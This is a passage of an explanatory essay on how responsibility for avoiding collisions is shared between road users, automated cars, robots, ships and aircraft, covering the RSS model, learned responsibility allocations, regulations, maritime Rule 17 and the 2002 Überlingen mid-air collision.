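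Small changes to the rules would destroy this property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one ahead. To resolve such conflicts, a car would have to consider all the vehicles around it together, and the proof would no longer work.

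A drawback of RSS is that a car has no duty concerning accidents between others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, criticise this using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They describe a car that brakes repeatedly, so that the driver behind brakes too and a third car runs into the second. RSS, as they read it, permits the first car not to refrain from contributing to the collision. In their logic, choosing not to refrain from bringing something about is the same as bringing it about, so they conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents.

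The gap is real, although the formal argument does not quite fit the example. In the logic, a car brings about an accident only if its choice guarantees it, and the third driver could have prevented this one by keeping a safe distance. If all three cars had complied with RSS, the third would have had room to stop. The gap matters in mixed traffic, where a car that follows every rule can still make a crash between careless drivers more likely.

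Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find a different problem with right of way. Suppose the rule forbids any car to go through a junction unless all the others have given way to it. If a car skids and cannot avoid entering, the logic implies that it ought to make the others give way, which it cannot do. They therefore reword the rule so that a car must not proceed if it has not been given the right of way. Because all the cars could obey this rule by waiting forever, they add a duty, held by the group and not by any one car, to ensure that some car is given the right of way. Signs and traffic lights decide which car goes first at many junctions, but where they do not, a set of individual duties is incomplete.

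They did not analyse the rules about limited visibility and avoidable accidents, which they considered too vague to formalise, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give definitions for both.

### From duty to blame

The proper response also determines blame for an accident. A car is responsible if it did not comply. When the cars can see each other, the proof implies that at least one of them failed to comply before any collision, so at least one is always responsible. If both failed, both are responsible, and the definition does not divide responsibility between them.

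The test can hold the front car responsible for a rear-end collision, even though the driver behind is usually presumed to be at fault. In the earlier example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car responds properly but still hits it, the front car is responsible. The definition makes no exception for a driver who braked that hard to avoid a child.

Under RSS, a collision with a hidden vehicle can leave nobody clearly responsible. A car may assume that vehicles it cannot see keep to reasonable speeds, and that drivers it can see respond properly to whatever is in front of them. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance on a motorway, and the one ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car cannot swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead had left room to stop. The driver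 who swerved broke a rule but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whom to blame. They could resolve this by requiring every driver to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden by the car ahead. At 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s², this would mean following at 45 m or more, which they consider unrealistic.

Hasuo describes the five rules as contracts between road users and suggests that a record of compliance would be strong evidence that a car had acted responsibly. This would help manufacturers, whose liability is hard to predict. However, the record would show only that the car had followed the formal rules, and a court could still decide that reasonable care required more.

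### Who sets the numbers

Both the safe distance and the blame depend on the parameters, and a manufacturer free to choose them would have a reason to pick optimistic values. If it assumed that front cars never brake harder than 6 m/s², its cars could follow at 32 m instead of 40.4 m, and a front car that braked at 7 m/s² would be at fault by the manufacturer's reckoning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other. The values could differ for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars, which usually respond faster than people.

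Standards and regulations have so far adopted the general approach without requiring the RSS formula. IEEE, an engineering association, published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. According to the working group's web page, *WG*, it contains a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in certain scenarios. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), a presentation from the drafting period, gives the maximum braking of a leading car as an example of what developers need to agree on. Worked examples of how to use the assumptions appear only in non-binding annexes. The standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and meeting it does not guarantee that a car is safe.

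The working group has continued to add to it. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists an April 2025 guide to applying the assumptions, with methods for identifying suitable values or ranges, and a May 2026 amendment that covers more scenarios and road users. The group's voting members are eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend occasionally as observers, which differs from the arrangement Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

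Governments have agreed on general duties. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, the United States and others, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the same draft, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Both requirements are close to the duty of care and to the aim of RSS.

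The regulators also had to distinguish causing a collision from being in one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a proposal to stop listing collisions as an example of failing to meet the requirements, on the grounds that the automated car does not cause every collision it is in and cannot avoid some of them.

But the draft set no quantitative performance requirements, as Sidley notes. Instead, each manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. An earlier, narrower rule, UN Regulation 157 of 2021, is more specific. For three types of motorway event, it provides two driver models that separate accidents an automated car must avoid from those it could not have prevented, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

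Individual countries may add detail to the new regulations. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* mention a Chinese national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions. Sidley expects that the US government will almost certainly not copy the UN text into national law. Without common values for the braking limits of the car in front, two manufacturers could assume different ones, and after a crash between their cars, each could calculate that the other's car was responsible.

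## Can the shares be learned from how people behave?

People divide the work of avoiding a collision unequally, and the division depends on the situation. Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues measured 1,215 head-on encounters between a lone walker and a pair in an underground shopping street in Osaka (*Asymmetries in Group-Individual Collision Avoidance due to Social Factors*, 2024). On average, the lone walkers swerved by 403 mm and the members of the pairs by 340 mm. When observers rated the pair as interacting strongly, the figures were 450 and 359 mm. When the pair was not interacting, they were almost equal, at 383 and 382 mm.

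An equal split would miss this difference, as would rules based only on position and right of way. If two drivers in neighbouring lanes want to swap lanes, RSS requires both to stop drifting towards each other once they get too close, but it does not specify who goes first. Some researchers therefore estimate the shares from records of how people move.

In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) used recorded driving to estimate what a reasonable driver might do in a dangerous situation. Their automated car then prepared for the worst of those actions instead of the worst physically possible. This reduced the proportion of states counted as unsafe only slightly, from 10.9 to 9.8 per cent. The automated car was still solely responsible for avoiding harm, and the researchers left the question of dividing that responsibility to future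 work.

### A limit that recorded drivers keep to

Cosner and colleagues use a neural network to estimate γ from a map image of the scene and the positions and speeds of two cars. They trained it on real traffic recordings from Boston's Seaport district, part of the nuScenes dataset. They assume that each driver pursues some unknown goal but always obeys the responsibility-aware condition for some value of γ. Training adjusts the network towards values of γ for which the recorded drivers would have met that condition.

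In the example of two robots on a line, each robot's speed limit was 1.5 − γ m/s. Suppose that recordings of A in that situation show speeds of up to 1.25 m/s. A's γ can then be at most 0.25, because otherwise A would have broken its limit. But a γ of 0 or −3 also fits the recordings, because A may have been moving more slowly than its limit allowed. Cosner and colleagues describe the problem as not knowing whether an agent acted "because it wanted to" or "because it had to".

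Their solution is to prefer the largest γ that the records allow, which is 0.25 here. A stricter limit leaves fewer possible actions, so the recorded ones become more probable. The training formula also contains a term that keeps γ small, so the network only approximates this solution.

The trained network gives a car more responsibility for the vehicle ahead than for the one behind. It also gives a large share to a car waiting at a junction while another crosses. Both results match ordinary expectations. The network covers only pairs of cars whose headings differ by no more than 100 degrees, because the recordings didn't include lane directions.

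Cosner and colleagues then used the learned shares as a safety filter in 120 simulated ten-second scenarios. To give the filter something to correct, they added an acceleration of 1 m/s² to a model of human driving.

| | Worst case | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the condition | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
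| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (score) | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

Sharing the work is clearly more compatible with human driving than the worst-case assumption, which would have ruled out 44 per cent of what the recorded drivers did. The evidence that learned shares are better than equal ones is much weaker. The difference in safety is one run against three out of 120, which could easily be due to chance. Equal shares were also compatible with slightly more of the human driving, even though the network was trained to match it. The preference for a large γ may explain this, since a larger γ makes the condition stricter.

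The same numbers can help to analyse a crash. In one of two examples from Cosner and colleagues, a car hits another from behind at a junction. For more than two seconds before the crash, the rear car had the larger γ, and it broke its condition badly several times while the front car mostly met its own. The researchers conclude that the rear car was responsible.

Their other example is less clear. A car turns onto a road in front of another car already driving along it. The turning car has the larger share at first, but the shares become similar as it enters the lane. The other car keeps accelerating. Both cars break their conditions, but the accelerating car does so by much more, so Cosner and colleagues call it "ultimately culpable" although the turning car should not have pulled out. They acknowledge that this reading is subjective. It also judges both drivers by a standard based on what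 other drivers in Boston usually do.

### How much each driver gives up

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired action. Their model assumes that the agents' actions together meet the safety condition with the smallest possible weighted sum of squared departures from their desired actions. Each agent has its own weight, which they also call γ. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one.

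In Cosner and colleagues' work, a larger γ means more responsibility, but here it means less. A larger γ increases the agent's penalty for changing its plans, so the agent changes them less. An agent with a γ of 0 does all the avoiding.

Take the two robots on a line again. Each wants to travel at 2 m/s, and together they must give up 1 m/s. Suppose that departures cost A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 3. If A gives up *p* and B gives up *q*, the model minimises

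*p*² + 3*q*², with *p* + *q* = 1.

At the minimum, shifting a little more of the work from one robot to the other no longer lowers the total, which requires *p* = 3*q*. A therefore gives up 0.75 m/s and B gives up 0.25 m/s. The total cost is 0.75, compared with 1 if they split the work equally. (This ignores two extra terms in the formula: one penalises large actions, and the other allows the agents to break the safety condition at a high price.)

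Only the ratio of the weights matters in this calculation, so they can be scaled to sum to one, giving 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. In the notation of Cosner and colleagues, the same split is a γ of 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Moving from equal sharing to this split raises A's γ from 0 to 0.25 in their notation but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 in the newer notation.

To learn the weights, Remy and colleagues start with a guess, calculate the actions it would produce, compare them with the recorded actions and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. They first tested this method on artificial data generated from known weights, with random noise added. It recovered the weights for groups of two and six agents. This shows that the method works when people behave as the model assumes and their desired actions are known.

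They then applied it to recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. No traffic rule determined who should go first. When a faster car overtook a slower one, the model assigned more of the responsibility to the slower car, because it had made room. Training on the whole set of recordings gave a similar result.

The method failed when both cars started side by side at the same speed. Sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other did, so the model assigned both equal responsibility in every situation. Relying on this average can be dangerous. If A slows to 1.5 m/s because it expects B to do half the slowing, but B is one of the drivers who don't slow down at all, they approach each other at 3.5 m/s, above the safe limit of 3 m/s.

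Cosner and colleagues' approach would also have trouble with such records. Suppose that in the same situation A sometimes travels at 2 m/s while B travels at 1 m/s, and sometimes the reverse, and that every encounter is safe. To fit all the records, each robot's γ can be at most −0.5, so the two sum to at most −1. The safety proof requires a sum of at least zero, so no single pair of γ values can fit every encounter and satisfy the proof.

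### A range of possible shares

*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) addresses this by learning a probability distribution over the weights, where a larger weight still means less responsibility. The network takes a description of the scene and some random numbers, and produces a set of weights. If it is run repeatedly on one scene, A can make way in some results and B in others.

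They tested the idea with two simulated agents approaching each other in a corridor. In the data they generated, the agents' average weights were equally likely to be 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse, and the exact values depended on the distance. The network recovered both possibilities instead of averaging them.

For real traffic, they used five minutes of drone-filmed driving records from one junction in the INTERACTION dataset. This gave about 30,000 data points, and they considered up to six cars at once. Nobody can observe a driver's weight, so they could not check the network's output directly. Instead, they used the weights to forecast the cars' positions over the next second, and counted a forecast as a miss if it was ever wrong by more than one metre.

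Forecasts that assumed every driver did as they wished were wrong by 0.41 m on average and missed 49.3 per cent of the time. Five versions of the responsibility model reduced the average error to between 0.18 and 0.22 m and the miss rate to between 8.7 and 10.1 per cent. A similar network that predicted the drivers' actions directly, without responsibility weights, did better, with an average error of 0.14 m and a miss rate of 1.3 per cent. The weights therefore leave out a good deal of what determines how people drive, although Remy and colleagues say they aim to understand interactions and not to make the best forecasts.

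Accurate forecasts are also poor evidence that the weights are right. Two of the five versions gave every car the same weight in every scene, apparently because most cars in the recordings travel at a nearly constant speed. These two had the smallest average errors, although their miss rates were slightly higher than the others'.

One of the other versions gave more plausible results in a scene with three cars at a junction, where the first to arrive was crossing, the second was waiting for it, and the last was approaching. At first, the network's output allowed for the last car either speeding up or slowing down. As that car got closer, the network assigned it more responsibility than the waiting car, while the crossing car's share stayed small throughout. This matches the custom that whoever arrives first goes first, but it is a single example that the researchers chose to discuss.

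### Did the driver want to slow down, or have to?

In both studies, Remy and colleagues infer a driver's responsibility from the gap between the driver's actions and what the driver wanted to do, but the recordings contain only the actions.

Suppose that A is recorded travelling at 1.25 m/s and B at 1.75 m/s, and that B wanted to travel at 2 m/s. The same recorded speeds fit different shares, depending on how fast A wanted to travel. If A also wanted to travel at 2 m/s, it gave up 0.75 m/s and did three-quarters of the slowing down. If A wanted to travel at 1.5 m/s, each gave up 0.25 m/s and their shares were equal. If A wanted to travel at 1.25 m/s, it gave up nothing and B did all the slowing down.

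In 2024, Remy and colleagues wrote a rule by hand for each driver's desired actions. They assumed that each driver wants to steer towards the centre of the other lane, and steers more sharply the further the car has travelled. They also assumed that the driver in front wants to speed up and the driver behind wants to keep the same speed. They say it is unclear how to improve on this rule and suggest learning the desired actions from data in future.

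For the junction, Remy and colleagues assumed that every driver wants to travel at 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene, which cars reach as they leave. A driver who prefers to take junctions at 6 m/s would therefore seem to be making way for others even when nobody needs them to. The three versions of the model with the lowest miss rates allowed negative weights, which in effect reward a driver for departing from the assumed wish. This may mean the assumed wish was often wrong.

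Cosner and colleagues don't have to guess what drivers want, but only because they assume that everyone drives roughly as fast as their duty allows. They favor the largest possible γ, which gives A 0.25 and B −0.25 in all three cases above. If A simply likes to drive slowly, Cosner and colleagues mistake that preference for a duty.

Records of the same people when nobody is in their way would help. *Ecological data reveal imbalances in human–human collision avoidance*, by Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues, added such a comparison a year after the Osaka measurements. Lone walkers were still the main contributors to avoidance. But pairs who interacted more also walked less directly when they were undisturbed, so part of their sideways movement in an encounter may not have been avoidance. This kind of comparison shows what people do when they are free to choose, which the driving studies had to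 assume.

### From what drivers do to what they ought to do

Even a perfect estimate of the shares would only describe how people behave. Suppose a nervous cyclist meets a car, and cyclists in that position usually do three-quarters of the slowing down. An automated car that learned the shares from these encounters would do a quarter of the slowing down and leave the rest to the cyclist. The cyclist would then have the larger duty because cyclists already do most of the slowing down.

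People also make way for reasons that few would defend as a basis for a rule. *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* found that pedestrians in a busy shopping street were more likely to step aside for taller people. Its statistical model, based on 1,018 pedestrians, predicts that 54 per cent would make way for a man of 170 cm and 84 per cent for a man of 200 cm. Height explained only about 7 per cent of the variation for men and 5 per cent for women.

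A pedestrian's race can also affect whether drivers yield. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three White men try to cross a road in 88 trials. The Black men waited 32 per cent longer than the White men, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. Six men are a small sample, but a self-driving car that learned how to treat pedestrians from such drivers could also learn their bias.

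A model can pass on these patterns only if its inputs reveal them. The network of Cosner and colleagues receives positions, speeds and a map, so it can recognise a timid driver only from these. The 2026 model also receives up to three seconds of each road user's past movement and can account for whether that user is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car. This information should improve its predictions, but it also makes it easier for the model to detect hesitation and assign more of the work to whoever hesitates.

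In the lane-swapping results, slower drivers made room for faster ones, so the model assigned the faster car less responsibility. Making this a rule would create a bad incentive, because a car could reduce its responsibility by speeding up.

There is still some reason to follow observed shares, because a rule that nobody expects can cause crashes. Keeping to the right is a good rule mainly because everyone else does it, and a car that kept left for the sake of fairness would be dangerous. It matters little which side people have settled on. The case for following a custom is much weaker when it regularly burdens one group more than another. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* argues that a society has to agree on how its traffic should work, balancing competing interests. It also asks why cars that drive better than people should follow rules designed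 around human error.

One alternative is to assign responsibility according to who creates the danger. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) simulated cars merging onto a motorway and compared the risk each car created with the risk it would have created under a safe reference policy. A car is responsible only for the excess, so caution alone does not increase its share. How much each car must reduce its risk also depends on how much it can.

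In dense traffic, their system cut the crash rate by 56 per cent compared with the best other method they tested. It differed from those methods in several ways, so we cannot credit the improvement to this definition of responsibility alone. Someone also has to choose the reference policy, which involves a judgement about how cars should drive.

A designer can also use observed shares to predict how other people will behave without adopting those shares as the automated car's own duty. In the notation of Cosner and colleagues, the records of the cyclist and the car give a γ of 0.25 for the cyclist and −0.25 for the car. The car's maker could set the car's γ to zero. The car would then be limited to 1.5 m/s rather than 1.75 m/s. If the cyclist still kept to 1.25 m/s, they would approach each other at 2.75 m/s, although 3 m/s would be safe. The lower limit would delay the car slightly but let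 the cyclist speed up to 1.5 m/s without making the encounter unsafe.

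## What happens when the counterpart ignores its share?

The safety proofs for shared duties assume that the counterpart does its part. The two robots on a line show how quickly the protection can disappear when it does not. The free space between robots A and B, *h*, begins at 3 m, and with equal shares neither may travel faster than *h*/2 m/s. Suppose A keeps to this limit, while B ignores it and continues at its planned 2 m/s. The gap then shrinks at the sum of their speeds:

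d*h*/d*t* = −(*h*/2 + 2).

The solution is *h* = 7*e*^(−*t*/2) − 4, which reaches zero after about 1.1 seconds. In that time B travels 2.2 m and A travels 0.8 m, slowing from 1.5 m/s to a stop just as B runs into it. A's limit never drops below zero while there is still a gap, so its own share never requires it to back away.

A could have stayed safe by taking on the whole duty of avoiding a collision. The pair may close at up to *h* m/s, and B accounts for 2 m/s of that, which leaves *h* − 2 for A. Under this limit, A starts at 1 m/s, stops after 0.4 seconds and then reverses, at a speed that approaches 2 m/s as B gets closer. The gap becomes very small but never reaches zero. A must be able to reverse at 2 m/s and have enough room to do so, because after five seconds it is 7 m behind its starting point. If there were a wall 3 m behind that point, reversing would only delay the collision.

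A's new limit is the same as under worst-case planning, which rarely lets robots make progress through a crowd. A backup duty is a compromise in which the agent does only its own share at first and takes on more when the counterpart visibly fails to do the rest.

The agent then has to decide when to switch. If A could change its speed instantly, it could wait until the last moment. But if it can accelerate or brake at no more than 4 m/s², it must begin its emergency reversal 0.8 seconds after the start, while the gap is still about 0.7 m. A has only that long to find out whether B is ignoring the rule or is just slow to respond.

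### An extra duty for cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a backup duty to RSS for a car whose neighbour does not make its proper response. The car must carry out an evasive manoeuvre if a legal one exists. An evasive manoeuvre is a planned movement that avoids a collision and leaves the two cars a safe distance apart. To be legal, it must begin in a way that respects the car's duties to all other road users and stay within the normal limits on braking, accelerating and swerving. A car may therefore brake hard to avoid the other car, but no harder than the driver behind has to allow for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted to avoid a duty so broad that cars would have to drive very slowly.

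The car plans its manoeuvre on the assumption that the offender will carry on as before. It assumes that a braking offender will brake until it stops, and that one accelerating or moving at a steady speed will continue to do so. This is more cautious than the basic rule, under which the car expects the offender to obey, but less cautious than a worst-case assumption, which might leave the car with no available manoeuvre.

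The two cars driving side by side at 20 m/s show how much this duty can achieve. One drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, and the danger begins when they are 1.4 m apart. The drifting car has half a second to respond, so it breaks the rule only if it is still drifting after that, when the gap is 0.9 m. The other car can move away sideways, but at the permitted 0.2 m/s² this delays contact only from 0.9 to 1.0 seconds. It can also brake at up to 8 m/s² and drop back 4 m in that second.

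If the cars overlap by less than 4 m along the road, the second car can escape by dropping behind, provided it reacts at once. If they are fully alongside and longer than 4 m, no legal manoeuvre lets it escape, and RSS requires only the basic proper response. If it had braked as soon as the danger began, it could have dropped back nearly 8 m in the 1.4 seconds available. RSS permits this early braking but does not require it. A car that did it every time would brake hard for many drivers who were about to straighten up anyway.

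The evasive manoeuvre can also fail because the offender changes behaviour. If the drifting driver notices the danger and brakes too, the cars stay alongside each other. The second car can make a new plan, but it has lost time. Evasive manoeuvres never conflict with the basic duties, so the proof that cars do not collide if all of them comply still holds. However, the proof does not cover encounters with an offender who behaves unpredictably.

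### Three stages at sea

The international collision regulations for ships divide the backup duty into stages. Briggs and Hamblen (2021), in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, a judgment of the UK Supreme Court, set out the rules for two power-driven vessels on crossing courses. The vessel that has the other on its starboard (right) side is the give-way vessel. It must keep out of the way by early and substantial action, and avoid crossing ahead of the other if it can. Rule 17 applies to the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel:

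- At first, it must keep its course and speed.
- As soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, it may act to avoid a collision by itself.
- Once the vessels are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone, it must do whatever will best help.

The first stage makes the stand-on vessel predictable. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that holding course makes it easy for the other vessel to keep clear, whereas the two could collide if both changed course.

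The second stage leaves the timing to the stand-on vessel's crew. The Court of Appeal, in the same case, described this as a possible "judgment call". Two other provisions make that judgement easier. Changes of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, so a crew that sees no such change has some reason to think that none is coming. And a stand-on vessel that acts in the second stage should, if possible, not turn to port (left) for a vessel on its port side. The give-way vessel would normally turn right to pass behind the stand-on vessel, so if the stand-on vessel turned left and the give-way vessel then turned late, they could turn into each other's path. The maritime rule thus accounts for a late correction by the offender, which the RSS assumption does not.

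The third stage may come too late for the stand-on vessel to prevent a collision alone. In the robot example, if both robots can change speed equally fast, A and B lose the ability to prevent the collision alone at the same moment, and after that both must act. The geometry is different for ships on crossing courses, but the rule similarly requires only the action that will "best aid to avoid collision". The crew also has to judge what the other ship can still do, which depends on how fast that ship can turn or stop.

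The case shows how little last-minute action can achieve. The container ship *Ever Smart* and the tanker *Alexandra 1* collided outside the port of Jebel Ali in 2015. The parties disputed whether the crossing rules applied near the mouth of a channel, but they agreed on how the ships had moved. For 23 minutes the compass bearing from each ship to the other hardly changed, which is the standard sign of a collision course. The tanker's master had misunderstood a radio conversation and believed *Ever Smart* would try to pass behind the tanker.

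Two minutes before the collision, the tanker's master saw that *Ever Smart* was not turning and put the tanker's engines full astern, but this had little effect on its speed. Half a minute before the collision, the tanker's master radioed *Ever Smart* to turn hard to starboard. *Ever Smart*'s master gave the order, but the container ship still struck the tanker at 12.4 knots. According to Briggs and Hamblen, the trial judge found that *Ever Smart* had kept a poor lookout and gone too fast.

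### Stepping in too early, too late or too reliably

An agent that compensates early may collide with a counterpart that corrects its mistake late. Suppose the rule in the corridor is to keep right, but B approaches on its own left, so both robots are heading for the same wall. If A crosses to its left just as B notices the error and moves to its right, they meet at the other wall. A would do better to stop, because that helps whichever way B goes. But a large ship takes a long time to stop and an airliner cannot stop in the air, so their crews may have to choose a direction.

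Waiting makes such a clash less likely but leaves less time to act. The best moment to act depends on how quickly the agent can manoeuvre, how likely the counterpart is to correct itself, and how bad the effects of a needless manoeuvre would be. For the robots on a line, acting too early causes only a short delay, so A should switch well before its 0.8 seconds are up. In the corridor, however, acting too early could cause the crash.

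Compensating also gives the counterpart a reason to shirk. If B knows that A will always compensate, B can keep going at 2 m/s. A starts at 1 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s and ends up reversing, while B follows its original plan. B has in effect chosen how to divide the duty, and the more reliably A compensates, the safer this is for B. If A never compensated, B would have to slow down to protect itself, but A would also collide with robots that failed to do their share only because of a faulty sensor.

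The effect could persist if designers learn shares from recorded behaviour. A network like that of Cosner and colleagues, trained on A's repeated concessions, would probably assign A the larger share, so an emergency measure would become A's normal responsibility.

A rule can discourage shirking while keeping the backup. Under Rule 17, the give-way vessel still has its own duty, and it cannot count on early help because the second stage is optional. Under RSS, a car that did not respond properly is still responsible for an accident. However, neither provision penalises the offender when the other party's evasive action prevents an accident. A party that shirks often and is usually rescued may therefore gain from it, unless an authority also penalises near misses.

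### Two crews, two plans

On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) assigns the shares during the encounter. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how it works. Each unit uses signals from nearby aircraft to recalculate every second how long it will be until they are closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain and tells them to climb or descend when 35 seconds remain. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the instructions by hand and should begin within five seconds.

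On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 ft near Überlingen, Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, 52 of them children. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while a colleague rested, a common practice at night. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport, using a second workstation and a different radio frequency.

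| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe. Its controllers try repeatedly to phone Zurich but cannot get through. |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 ft because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts to descend, TCAS issues an instruction to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain complies. |
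| 29 | The controller, having had no reply, repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew, who acknowledge it. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio. The controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but the aircraft keeps descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft. All 71 people on board die. |

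In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no official role on the flight pointed out twice that TCAS was calling for a climb. The first time, the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. Once the Tupolev was descending, the controller considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

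Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have prevented the collision by itself. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required separation, but it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A Swiss statement on the report cites simulations in which the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed the first TCAS instructions. The Tupolev's crew ignored its share of the TCAS plan because it was following the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

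### Why nobody corrected the mismatch

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also named deeper causes. The management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had for years tolerated one controller doing all the work at quiet times of night, and the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

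One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but another left the choice to the captain's best judgement. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to keeping watch and obeying controllers. The airline's rules forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but gave no clear directions for what to do if a controller ordered one. The crew had been trained on TCAS but could not practise using it in a simulator, because their simulators lacked the equipment.

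The rules also transferred responsibility without ensuring that both parties knew. Under ICAO's procedures, once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow a TCAS instruction, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The Boeing left its path about half a minute before the collision. Its crew did not report this until 23 seconds after receiving the instruction, because the copilot had been away from his seat and the radio frequency was busy. TCAS did not automatically send the information to the ground, so the controller continued to direct the Tupolev without knowing that the Boeing was also descending.

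Doing more of one's own share does not help when the counterpart is moving in the same direction. When the conflict persisted, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster, but this made matters worse. The height difference between the aircraft shrank as the crew complied.

The version of TCAS on board could also reverse its instructions, which would have sent the Boeing up and the Tupolev down. It could do so only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first instruction and at least four remained before the collision. The Boeing also had to be more than 100 ft above the Tupolev already, and the calculated distance at their closest point had to be greater in the new direction. BFU reports that the situation never met these conditions. The designers chose such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which could make pilots stop trusting the system. But two aircraft that descend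 together from almost the same height may never get 100 ft apart, so the 100 ft condition can also block a necessary reversal.

### Disagreement about the causes

Three of the states involved in the investigation disagreed with parts of the report. BFU published their statements in its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, objected that the conclusions could seem to blame individuals whose working conditions had set them up to fail. It wanted stronger criticism of Skyguide's management, which knew about the maintenance work but left one controller alone. Skyguide's own rules for working alone required fully functioning radar and communications and a visual conflict warning, and that night's arrangements did not meet those requirements. Bahrain also criticised the Tupolev's crew for not agreeing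 on a plan before the first TCAS warning, although they had seen the other aircraft on their display.

Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow TCAS because they had already descended to 35,500 ft and the controller had told them of traffic above them at 36,000 ft. But on BFU's timeline, TCAS first instructed the crew to climb just as they began to descend, and the controller mentioned the traffic at 36,000 ft only later. Russia's argument therefore better explains why the crew kept descending than why they did not climb at first.

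Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision, since they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller directing the Tupolev down. In effect, Russia was saying they should have compensated for the Tupolev's failure to climb. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. Climbing would have helped the Boeing only if the Tupolev kept descending, and the Tupolev's crew might have started to obey TCAS at any moment. In the last second the Tupolev's pilot did pull up sharply, just after the Boeing's pilot had pushed the controls fully forward to descend.

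Switzerland wanted the BFU to add a third immediate cause, because the Tupolev had continued through its assigned height of 35,000 ft at about 1,900 ft/min. The collision happened 110 ft below that height, so levelling off at exactly 35,000 ft might have prevented contact, but only narrowly.

### What followed

BFU's task was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, but others did assign it. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. When BFU published its report later that year, Skyguide accepted the criticism that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

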